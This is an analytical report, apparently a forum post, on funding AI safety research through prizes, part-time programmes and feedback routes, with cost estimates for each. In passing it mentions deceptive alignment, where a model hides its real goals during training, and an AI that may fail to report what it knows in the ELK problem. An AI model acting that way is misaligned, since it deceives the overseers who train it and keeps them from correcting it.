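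Alignment theory is the hardest case. A proof can be much easier to check than to find, so a prize for proving a stated conjecture could work well. But experts disagree about which conjectures would make AI systems safer if proved. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. He mentions a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that a diverse panel would award once its members were highly confident that alignment was solved. But he thinks many smaller advances are more likely than one final breakthrough, and a prize for the last step would pay nothing for the earlier ones.

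A funder could instead ask experts to choose a few open mathematical questions and offer modest prizes for answers. The experts would choose the questions only once, and checking the answers would take much less time. Part-time contributors would know exactly what they had to do, but somebody would still have to pay for work on questions that nobody can yet state precisely. Delaney also considers AI policy a poor subject for prizes, because deciding whether a policy idea is good can be harder than thinking of it.

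Replying to OscarD on the forum, a user called Austin said prize organisers focus too much on the size of the prize and too little on finding entrants. They need to approach likely people, make it easy to take part and respond quickly to early ideas, all of which takes staff time. Austin was less keen on essay prizes than on more ambitious ones, and liked the idea of an annual award for the best safety work in which prestige would matter more than money. Chris Leong answered that money can help a new award gain prestige. The agricultural society followed a similar path because it lacked funds, giving more medals and fewer cash prizes over the years once winning had become worth advertising.

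## What AI safety prizes have produced

Between November 2017 and the end of 2018, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran four rounds of an AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. They accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas. Forum posts and papers were equally eligible. For the first two rounds, they also named each winner's employer, so readers can check what kinds of contributors won.

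### The AI Alignment Prize

The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew over 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, wrote that this was much more than they had dared to hope for, and raised the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the first prize of $5,000 for a post classifying the ways things go wrong when someone pursues a stand-in for a goal instead of the goal itself, as when a school judged on test scores teaches children only to pass tests. One reader later worked with Garrabrant to turn part of the post into a paper.

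Participation then fell. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) received 37 entries and again gave away $15,000. The third round had 12 participants. The organizers thought two and a half months might have been too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half months, and got 10 entries. They paid out $20,000 and ended the prize (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019).

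In the standard contest model, a fall in entries should correct itself, because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. By the fourth round there were four awards for ten entries, and one reader made this argument when asking the organisers to continue. Slepnev answered that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but it shrank as entries fell. He also said it was no fun to work on a project that wasn't growing.

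Some readers also said that competing looked pointless because the winners seemed to be established researchers with polished work. One had felt discouraged as early as the second round but carried on for reasons other than the prize. If these readers were typical, people's beliefs about who would win affected participation more than the actual odds, which kept improving.

The lists of winners support those beliefs. In the first two rounds, people with a research employer took eight of the 11 awards and $25,000 of the $30,000. The other $5,000 went to three winners whom the organisers described as unaffiliated. Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Vanessa Kosoy each won in three of the four rounds. Their awards, including one Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski, came to $28,000 of the $60,000 paid out over all four rounds. The results posts list only the winners, so the outsiders' share could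 be small because few of them entered or because their entries were worse.

One reader claimed that none of the winners had a full-time project other than alignment. Alexander Turner, who won $2,500 in the third round, replied that he had been taking courses and doing research on molecule design at the time. He had spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on his winning idea, which was to limit an AI's side effects by approving certain kinds of change in advance. A second post that shared the award took him about 13 hours. In the next round he won one of the two first prizes, worth $7,500.

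Turner clearly won as a part-time contributor, although he was a graduate student rather than someone with an unrelated career. It is less clear that the prize caused the work, because he had developed the initial idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and later used it for a statistics project.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered much larger sums for progress on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI guarding a diamond knows that a thief has taken it and put a fake picture in front of the camera. The problem is how to train the AI to report the theft when the people training it would be just as happy with an answer that matched the picture.

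*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the contest as a kind of game. An entrant proposed a training method, and ARC tried to describe a situation in which it would fail. A method that avoided every failure ARC had already described won at least $5,000, even if ARC then thought of a new way for it to fail. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

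The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but its staff wrote that most explored approaches they had also considered, and that they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Mark Xu, who with Christiano was then ARC's whole research staff, commented afterwards that they had mostly ruled out a simple trick. He gave perhaps a one in three chance that a complete solution was possible.

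Two people judged the contest, which would have taken them both about two and a half weeks if they spent an hour on each proposal. They acknowledged that they made many fuzzy judgment calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes.

One winner, known only as P, complained that ARC had dismissed another of their proposals with a counterexample that did not apply to it. An ARC researcher replied at length before realising that the reply was about a different one of P's submissions. The researcher then agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than some similar ones, but still expected it to fail. Reaching that assessment of one entry out of 197 took a long technical exchange, and entries to theoretical contests will often be this hard to judge.

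Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists names and amounts for the first $70,000 in prizes but no employers, so it is hard to tell how many of the winners were outsiders. John Maxwell, apparently the same person who won as an unaffiliated entrant in 2018, received $2,000 for a proposal he had made before the contest began.

### Tasks on which bigger models did worse

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, could check entries much more easily. Larger language models usually do better at almost everything, but the contest asked for tasks on which they do worse, since these might show that ordinary training was teaching them something harmful. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, show the effect on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and explain why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the examples on private models from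 Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk in one company's models.

The prompt in one winning task first describes several bets where the sensible choice also happened to pay off. It then describes someone who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and won. The bet loses about $47 on average, so taking it was a mistake. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to label the decision correct.

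*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 submissions over two rounds. The prize offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, no entry deserved the grand prize because none revealed a robust problem with major long-term relevance. A funder with a stated standard can withhold a prize when no entry meets it, as the Royal Agricultural Society did in 1877.

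Some of the findings soon went out of date. Within months, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored close to 100% on the task about bets. Google's PaLM models also reversed the trend on several other tasks, although the largest model often did little better than guessing. Forum users found that adding "let's think step by step" to the question fixed many of the failures.

The tasks were still useful, because other researchers used them to discover that performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow and then gets better, so tests on small models can mislead people about large ones. McKenzie and colleagues put the data online and made the 17 winning entrants co-authors of their paper. One of them is listed only as "The Floating Droid". The judges could assess that person's dataset without knowing anything about their career, which would be harder with a research plan.

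Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel could use their $50,000 puzzle to identify people who were good at finding hidden triggers, but they learned nothing new from the answer.

### Essays about the future of AI

When the Future Fund collapsed, its essay competition still had more than a month to run. Schukraft promised that Open Philanthropy's replacement would accept anything published since the original competition opened on 23 September 2022, but said it would have less prize money and different judges.

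Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on how likely it is that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, and how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of such a system if it arrives by 2070. The judges were anonymous employees, and two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed their beliefs. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 already ranged from about 10% to 45%, so an essay could change one judge's mind by arguing for an estimate that another judge already held.

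Most of the six winners argued for less alarm than is common in the field. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals during training, has a less than 1% chance of occurring by default. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

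At the same time, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people had debated and forecast existential risks. Schukraft described its results as the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The institute had not entered the contest. It had run the tournament before the contest existed and without money from Open Philanthropy, which suggests that the contest was not necessary for good work of this kind.

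Schukraft's list of the winners didn't include their jobs. Halperin and another winner, Michael Cohen, had commented on the first announcement months before the contest opened, so at least two of the winners were already following the forum. Their comments don't show whether anyone was paying them to work on AI safety.

### What each entry cost

| Contest | Offered | Awarded | Entries | Awards | Prize money per entry |
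|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | $5,000 | $15,000 | over 40 | 6 | under $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 37 | 5 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 12 | 2 | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 4 | $2,000 |
| ELK | up to $50,000 per proposal | $274,000 | 197 | 56 | $1,391 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | $55,000 | 99 | 11 | $556 |
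| AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | $225,000 | 135 | 6 | $1,667 |

These are low prices for research, but the entries differ so much that the last column is a poor guide to value. An ELK proposal could be a few pages long. One person spent about five hours studying ARC's report and another hour writing a proposal. If everyone had worked at that speed, the 197 proposals would have taken about 1,200 hours, and ARC would have paid around $230 an hour, more than the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers. At 20 hours per proposal, the rate falls to $70. Nobody seems to have asked the entrants how long they took, so it is unclear whether ARC got cheap labour.

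The Inverse Scaling Prize looks like better value. For $55,000, the organisers got 11 tested datasets that other researchers went on to use. At $150 an hour, each $5,000 prize would have bought about 33 hours of a researcher's time, which is not long to find a new failure, build hundreds of examples and test them. The organisers also got to read the losing entries for free. But the $556 figure leaves out the time they spent on two rounds of reviews and the tests they needed Anthropic and DeepMind to run.

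### Whether the contests added any work

Dividing the prize money by the number of entries also treats every entry as new work. The AI Alignment Prize paid about $600 per entry over its four rounds. If half of those entries would have appeared anyway, it paid about $1,200 for each extra one. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that contests produce extra work, steer researchers towards better topics or move money to the right people. He later added that some contests can certainly increase the amount of work.

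Porby, the part-time grantee, wrote the essay for the Future Fund's competition, using only time that would otherwise have gone to non-AI business. The promise of a prize therefore produced extra work that the fund never had to pay for. Porby also reported being tempted by a later prize to hold back information so that an entry would look more original. Porby published the information anyway, but other entrants might not.

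Two winners of the AI Alignment Prize gave similar accounts. Garrabrant's winning post had been about 20% written for months, and he thought he would probably not have finished it without the prize. Writing it also got him started on publishing other posts. Kosoy, who won $7,500 for an essay on her research agenda, said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems.

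These are good reasons to think the prize added something, but Garrabrant and Kosoy were both at MIRI. The prize seems to have led salaried researchers to write up what they already knew. That can be good value for a funder, since someone else has already paid for the research, but it gives little support to Oblinger's claim that prizes would bring in people without full-time funding.

There is less evidence about those people. An amateur reader said the first round had prompted them to put real effort into alignment, mainly because it showed that serious researchers wanted ideas from people like them. Another considered writing more for the money but did no extra work. All of these people chose to comment, and the winners among them had reason to speak well of the prize. The organisers could have got a more reliable answer by asking every entrant what they would have done without the prize,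 preferably before announcing the results.

The organisers were willing to reward work that would have happened without the prize. In the second round, they gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on the ways an AI's goals can go wrong. A reader objected that the paper had obviously been under way before the contest and that paying for it would not lead to more research. Someone who described the prize money as their own, apparently Christiano, replied that people who do good alignment work should have plenty of money. They added that if only work prompted by the contest could win, every entrant would have to make up a story about how the prize had inspired them.

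Christiano's point about made-up stories is strong because nobody can check what an entrant would have done otherwise, but a funder can check whether someone has a salary or a grant. After the fourth round, a reader suggested subtracting any formal funding a winner had already received for the same work. Under that rule, an employee who wrote a paper at work would get little or nothing, while someone who wrote it at weekends would get the full prize. It would be hard to decide how much of a salary had paid for a particular blog post. A simpler version would give salaried winners the title and pass the money to the best entrant without funding.

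### Using a contest to find people

The ELK contest was disappointing as a way to solve a problem, but Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky entered too, and his proposals would have earned $15,000 if his board seat had not made him ineligible.

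A funder who wants new ideas gains little from twenty similar proposals, but an employer can learn a lot from them because everyone has attempted the same question and the judges know it well. Even a proposal that fails can show that its author understands the problem. Many capable people will still go unnoticed. ARC warned that not winning a prize was weak evidence about a proposal's value, and anyone too busy in January and February 2022 did not enter.

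In spring 2026, Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000 for the best answers of up to 1,000 words to one of four questions. One asked how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its $180 billion stake, and another what countries outside the AI supply chain should do. Patel wrote that the "not-so-secret point" was to hire a research collaborator. He expected that a job advertisement would bring him a thousand CVs, from which he couldn't judge who could make sense of a lot of unfamiliar technical material. He told people not to let a lack of expertise put them off.

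This seems a sensible way to spend $20,000. If a thousand people enter and each essay takes five minutes to read, judging takes about 83 hours, or $12,500 at $150 an hour. The total of $32,500 would be reasonable for finding one excellent researcher, and Patel also gets essays to publish. But he would be choosing someone who writes well in 1,000 words, and many good researchers don't. An earlier essay competition, run by the newsletter ChinaTalk and the prediction market Manifold, apparently led to the winner getting a job as an editor.

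The case for prizes as a way of finding people still rests mainly on organisers' hopes. ARC's results post does not mention any hires. If the contest led to two hires that ARC would not otherwise have made, the prizes cost $137,000 per hire. That might be a good price for a rare kind of theorist, but the same amount would fund more than 40 of BlueDot's Rapid Grants at their average size. It would also help to know whether winners were more likely to be working on alignment a year later than entrants who narrowly missed a prize.

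A contest can also discourage the people it is meant to find. One person who followed the AI Alignment Prize never entered because a winning post seemed to need about a month of work, which was impossible alongside a full-time job. In the discussion of the fourth round, one participant, apparently an organiser, eventually concluded that the money would do more good if it brought new people into the field. This person argued that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes competition, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better.

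## Part-time research programmes

Part-time research programmes bring beginners into the field with a planned project, a few teammates and a deadline, without making them compete for a prize. AI Safety Camp, where the goal misgeneralization team met, has run since 2018 and is now online.

### From spare hours to a finished project

AI Safety Camp chooses projects before it chooses most of the people. Anyone with an idea and some research experience can apply to lead a project, and the camp helps accepted leads write a plan. For the 2025 edition, it checked that leads had the skills and time to finish, and rejected projects that seemed likely to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Once the plans are public, each lead reads the applications to join and picks a team. According to the camp, this saves the organisers a lot of work, because handling team applications used to take more of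 their time than any other part of the camp.

AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition ran from January to April with 27 public projects. In early 2024, the camp had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per project. According to its *11th edition* page, team members were told to expect ten hours of work a week and a weekly meeting, or about 130 hours over three months. At that rate, a team of five would supply 650 hours, as much as one full-time researcher works in four months. Actual hours may be much lower, since by one account a team in an earlier edition spent only about a hundred hours on its project.

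In some earlier editions of AI Safety Camp, teams chose their own topics and had an outside mentor. Many mentors had little time and mostly gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. A project lead now does part of the work and has a personal interest in finishing it. At the end, the organisers publish what the teams produced. For the 2025 edition, they listed papers and community resources, but also a project to expand the campaign group PauseAI, so not all of the hours went into research.

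AI Safety Camp budgeted $61,000 to run 25 projects, all of it for two organisers' salaries. If five people on each project work 130 hours each, that is less than $4 of funding per hour of participants' time. Participants bear most of the burden because they usually work unpaid. The organisers would have needed to raise $300,000 to run 40 projects with stipends of $1,000 for team members and $1,500 for leads. For the next edition, AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 in basic costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

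### Mentored projects and weekend events

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, relies more on experienced people, matching beginners with mentors for three months of remote, part-time work. It offered more than 130 projects for the round from 16 February to 16 May 2026, about 50% more than in the previous autumn. About 58 were on alignment, testing and control of AI systems, and about 45 on policy. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, and mentors give 2 to 10, according to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*. Mentors typically have as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student.

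Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or about four per project. A mentor who gives five hours a week to four mentees spends 75 minutes on each, slightly more than the hour a week that made Oblinger's request for feedback look expensive. At $150 an hour, those five hours would cost $9,750 per project over 13 weeks, or about $2,400 per mentee. The net cost is probably lower because mentees help with the mentor's research, and it could be negative if the mentees are good.

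Mentors choose their own mentees, so the odds vary a lot between projects. In autumn 2025 the most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had an independent 9% chance, which roughly fits the first group, someone who applied to eight projects would have a 53% chance of getting a place. The lower actual figure suggests that mentors tend to turn down the same people.

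Each SPAR round ends with an online Demo Day, where teams present their work. The December 2025 event featured more than 90 projects, according to *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025). SPAR claims in *Research program for AI risks* that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. Preprints don't need a reviewer's approval, so this is better evidence that teams finish their projects than that their research is good.

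Apart Research runs weekend hackathons in which participants form teams, work on a set theme and submit a report. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams at a three-day event in April 2026, held online and at several sites (*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). At the Bogotá site of another event, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research before (*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*).

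By November 2025, Apart Research had received 485 reports from 45 of these events. In early 2026 it reported totals of more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and 22 peer-reviewed papers. That is at most about one paper for every 22 reports, and the papers presumably took much longer than a weekend. Weekend events may suit work that many people can share. For example, Apart's participants have written hundreds of test tasks for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

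MATS's Autumn 2026 fellowship pays people to do research full time for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, and fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding. It gives each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, about $30,000 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. The camp's $61,000 budget is about $490 per participant. An engineer who can't leave a job for ten weeks could still join the camp, but would have far less time for research and would usually work under someone less experienced.

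### Arb Research's assessment of the camp

The camp's organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to find out how much good the camp does. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to estimate the camp's conversion rate, the share of participants who became AI safety researchers because of it. They disclosed that Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and organisers could comment on the report before publication.

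All 249 past participants received a survey, and 24 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Elsewhere, Holton and Yagudin say that five called the camp pivotal, including Leech.

People with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, so the researchers also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found 21 who had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it, not counting the camp project and any follow-up to it. They then removed 13 people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. The other eight, or 7.9% of the 101, had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton estimated with 70% confidence that future camps would lead 5–10% of participants to change career.

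The cost per new researcher is then

cost = yearly budget / (participants × conversion rate)

Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher combines the small budget with the 5% rate and the large budget with the 10% rate. The other two combinations give $60,000 and $6,000. For comparison, Long-Term Future Fund grants for training averaged $53,000 a year, and they generously assumed that every grant produced a new researcher.

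The table adds the rates from the survey.

| Conversion rate | Basis | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 4 of 249, if no non-respondent was converted | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | low end of Holton's estimate | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 people tracked | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | high end of Holton's estimate | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 16.7% | 4 of 24 respondents | $3,600 | $18,000 |

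The survey results are consistent with a tenfold range of costs per new researcher, depending on how many of the 225 people who didn't reply became researchers through the programme. An overall conversion rate of 5–10% would require about 8 to 21 of them to have done so. If none did, a $300,000 camp would cost three and a half times as much per new researcher as a year's training grant.

The 1.6% floor is probably too low, because the researchers found their eight plausible converts without relying on the survey. Even if nobody in any other camp was converted, eight out of 249 is 3.2%, which gives a cost of $19,000 or $93,000. But eight is still a small number, and treating the 101 as a random sample of future participants gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

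Publication records also can't show what people would have done without the camp. A student who has published nothing may well publish something two years later anyway, and people who apply to an AI safety programme are already interested in the subject. But removing people with research experience in AI or a related field would exclude a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp. Either error could be large, and Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group of similar non-participants.

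### Objections to the comparison

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to comparing the camp with later stages of training as if they were alternatives for a funder. Some camp participants go on to MATS and then live on grants. A forum user called jacquesthibs, for example, left a job, spent four months learning and working on a camp project, attended MATS and then did about a year of independent research. If a convert needs the camp, a MATS fellowship and a year's training grant, the full cost is $95,000 to $113,000, excluding MATS's housing and staff. Each of the three may have been essential, so the same researcher could be counted as a result of each. Holton agreed that the programmes complement each other and that their costs aren't directly comparable.

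Kidd also thought the field lacked people who can plan and lead a good project more than it lacked money or beginners. If so, adding beginners achieves little unless someone can supervise them. But the camp would then also have a benefit that Holton and Yagudin left out, because several MATS alumni credit the camp and SPAR with teaching them to lead research.

Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, replied that the camp accepts less experienced leads than MATS does, so it can run many more projects and doesn't compete for the same few mentors. She admitted that having leads learn on the job could cause problems, but thought the camp was handling them. The success of this approach depends on whether inexperienced leads can choose projects worth doing. For the next edition, the organisers plan to examine the assumptions behind each project more strictly, which should help if the reviewers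 have good judgment.

Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, argued that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to assess as one programme. Leech replied that this was why the main estimates used only the online camps. But those camps predate the project-lead format, so the 5–10% figure may not apply to the camp as it runs now.

Holton and Yagudin accepted that producing more researchers would not help a field that lacked the money to employ them. A year later, the camp's organisers wrote that the main shortages were now in salary funding and the management of organisations. They also consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about the other leading AI companies, so by their own standards some conversions should count against the camp.

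### What the research itself is worth

Holton and Yagudin treated the camp mainly as a way to recruit researchers. They excluded camp projects from their count of publications and did not assess the quality of any research because they considered it too difficult. An engineer who did three months of excellent work and then returned to a day job would count as a failure in their estimate. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about part-time research, even though part-time research is what the camp consists of. At a 7.9% conversion rate and 130 hours each, participants would spend about 1,640 hours, most of a working year, on projects that the estimate leaves out for every new researcher it counts.

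No published study appears to have compared the quality of research from these programmes with that of work by full-time researchers. The most useful substitute measure may be whether funders support further work on the projects. AI Safety Camp lists about $1.4 million in later grants to 11 projects, but three of them received more than 80% of the money. Grants also reflect only what funders expected from the next stage, and funders may have been backing the people more than the results.

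The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has developed the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a unit that could measure both recruitment and research. A research engineer's year counts for a tenth of a research scientist's, and a year's work counts for 20% less than the same work done a year earlier. The full model makes several other adjustments.

In the discussion of the assessment, Holton tried to express the camp's results in this unit. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and works for ten years, $1 million buys 333 research years. Holton thought this was similar to the Center's estimates for ML Safety Scholars, its course for beginners. Another commenter, Joel Becker, pointed out that the figure ignored the discount and the lower weight for engineers. With the discount, ten years of work is worth

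1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 years

and even an endless career is worth only five. Holton then assumed that half of the converts become scientists and ignored the engineers, which reduced the result to about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year wait before people start work would roughly halve it again. At the 1.6% conversion rate and a $300,000 budget, it would be about 12 even without the wait.

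The corrected figure makes the camp look several times less cost-effective than ML Safety Scholars, if Holton's original comparison was right. But Holton had not read the Center's model in full, so the comparison is a poor basis for ranking the two programmes.

QARYs also give a rough idea of how much the part-time research could matter. A participant's 130 hours are 0.065 of a 2,000-hour working year, so the camp project would be worth 0.065 QARYs if a beginner's hour were as valuable as a scientist's. Even then, it would be worth less than a third of the later research, which averages 0.22 QARYs per participant with a 10% conversion rate and Holton's other assumptions. The project would be worth more than the later research only if the conversion rate were below about 3%.

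So Holton and Yagudin were probably right to focus on recruitment when judging the average participant. But the average could mislead if a few projects provide most of the value. Arb Research lists the goal misgeneralization paper among the camp's publications, and one paper like that could be worth more than dozens of ordinary projects.

SPAR could use a lottery to test whether taking part makes people more likely to become researchers. It tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places and that the difference between those accepted and rejected can be small. Mentors could shortlist people they would be equally happy to take, then draw lots for the places. The test would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 2% becoming researchers, and SPAR had 309 mentees in a single round. If the organisers also asked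 both groups two years later how many hours they spent on safety research, the results would include people who continued part-time.

Testing the projects' quality would be cheaper. Experts could grade camp reports mixed with reports by junior full-time researchers, without knowing which were which. At $150 an hour, the $10,000 the organisers paid Arb would buy about 67 hours of grading. That is almost two and a half hours for each of the 27 projects in the 2026 edition, though grading the full-time researchers' reports would cost extra.

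## How researchers outside organisations get feedback

In a part-time programme, a mentor or project lead reads a beginner's work for about three months. Before and after that, most people outside organisations have to find their own critics. Useful criticism has to come from someone who knows the subject, while the researcher can still change the work.

### What employees hear and outsiders miss

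Employees get a lot of criticism without asking for it. Someone describes an experiment over lunch, and a colleague mentions that another team tried it last year and it failed. A supervisor glances at a graph and asks about a missing control group. Remarks like these take a minute, and hardly anyone would write to a stranger to make them. A researcher who works alone hears almost none of them and may never find out what they missed.

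Late feedback can waste a lot of work. Suppose a project depends on a mistaken assumption that an expert would spot at once. An employee might hear about it in the first week. A part-timer working five hours a week might work on the project for 16 weeks before submitting a paper to a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, so the part-timer would learn of the mistake after about 29 weeks and 80 hours of work.

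Other routes are faster, but some are open only to people who already have a reputation. On LessWrong, users earn a score called "karma" from other people's votes on their posts and comments.

| Route | Wait for a response | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | minutes | people who share a workplace |
| LessWrong post | minutes, or no response at all | anyone whose first post the moderators approve |
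| LessWrong draft feedback | about a day | users with at least 100 karma |
| Alignment Forum submission | up to three days for a decision | anyone |
| Conference review | three months or more | anyone |

Formal review inside a company may be less helpful than outsiders imagine. A former OpenAI employee described it to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. If that is typical, an employee's main advantage in getting feedback is having colleagues nearby.

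Researchers with good colleagues also have less reason to go where outsiders could meet them. In 2023 David Krueger, who worked on the goal misgeneralisation paper, listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside academia usually gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. An outsider who gets a paper into a conference may therefore receive competent reviews from machine-learning researchers without reaching the alignment researchers whose opinion they most want.

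*No, you need to write clearer* suggests that newcomers can try out an idea more quickly by describing it on an AI safety Discord server, publishing it as a short informal post, or sending a draft to friends who read LessWrong. These all seem sensible, though some newcomers won't have such friends. Nobody appears to have measured how often newcomers get a useful reply when they email an expert they don't know.

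### Why so few experts read outsiders' drafts

The shortage of reviewers could be large, by a rough calculation. Suppose there are 6,000 outsiders, ten for each of the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count. Each works five hours a week and finishes three drafts a year, and each draft needs three hours from each of two reviewers. Reviewing all the drafts would take 6,000 × 3 × 6 = 108,000 hours a year.

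Suppose that 150 of the 600 funded researchers are experienced enough to give good criticism, and that each spends two hours a week on it for 50 weeks a year. Together they would supply 15,000 hours. If the funded researchers write an average of two drafts each per year, reviewing those drafts at six hours apiece would take 7,200 hours, leaving 7,800 for outsiders.

| Outsiders who write drafts | Drafts a year | Hours needed | Share the experts can cover |
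|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 18,000 | 108,000 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 54,000 | 14% |
| 600 | 1,800 | 10,800 | 72% |

The experts could review most of the drafts if there were only 600 active outsiders, but with 6,000 they would have to ignore nearly all of them. All of these inputs are guesses, and the two hours a week may be too high, since many senior researchers probably give strangers no time.

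Outsiders could do much of the reviewing themselves. If everyone spent six hours reviewing other people's work for each draft they wrote, there would be enough reviewing hours however many people joined. At three drafts a year, this would take 18 of a part-timer's 250 annual hours, or 7%. Beginners can spot a confusing argument or a missing experiment, but they are less likely to know that somebody has already refuted the idea, which is often what an outsider most needs to hear. It might therefore be sensible for peers to read every draft and pass the most promising tenth to experts. Reviewing a tenth of 18,000 drafts would take experts 10,800 hours, which is still more than the 7,800 available, but the shortfall would be far smaller than if they reviewed every draft.

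Unknown authors also take longer to assess, because readers have to check even the obvious things that they would trust a known author to have checked. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew, because he had to vet a "random person from the internet". Altair works outside the big organisations, so this preference isn't limited to them.

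Someone who spends three hours on a stranger's draft might get only a line in the acknowledgements, when they might have finished a section of their own paper instead. If the draft is bad, explaining why can take longer than reading it, particularly when the author lacks the background to follow the objection. A hasty answer can also be wrong, as when an ARC researcher replied to the wrong submission in the discussion of the ELK contest.

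Funders read a great deal of work by outsiders but often don't explain their rejections. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down 666 applications in the 11 months to March 2024. At 20 minutes each, explaining those rejections would have taken 222 hours, or 37 weeks for a manager who works six hours a week for the fund. Giving a reason can also start an argument, which would take up more of the fund's time on an application it had already rejected.

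Contests have the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* stated that entries would not be acknowledged or returned. Before the contest opened, Michael Cohen, later one of its winners, had suggested in a comment on Schukraft's first announcement that anonymous reviewers send their comments to the authors, let them reply, and then revise their reviews. The published rules include no such exchange. Writing comments on all 135 entries, at an hour per entry and $150 an hour, would have cost about $20,000, or 9% of the prize money. Every entrant, including the 129 or so who won nothing, would have received some criticism.

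### Contest rules that encourage secrecy

Some contests discourage people from seeking feedback. According to Oblinger, the Future Fund accepted only unpublished work. He understood that the fund wanted new work, but thought the rule was a "wet blanket" for part-timers. Someone who writes on Saturdays may need a year to develop an idea, and posting an early version is one of the few ways to get comments on it. Under the rule, that post could disqualify the finished essay.

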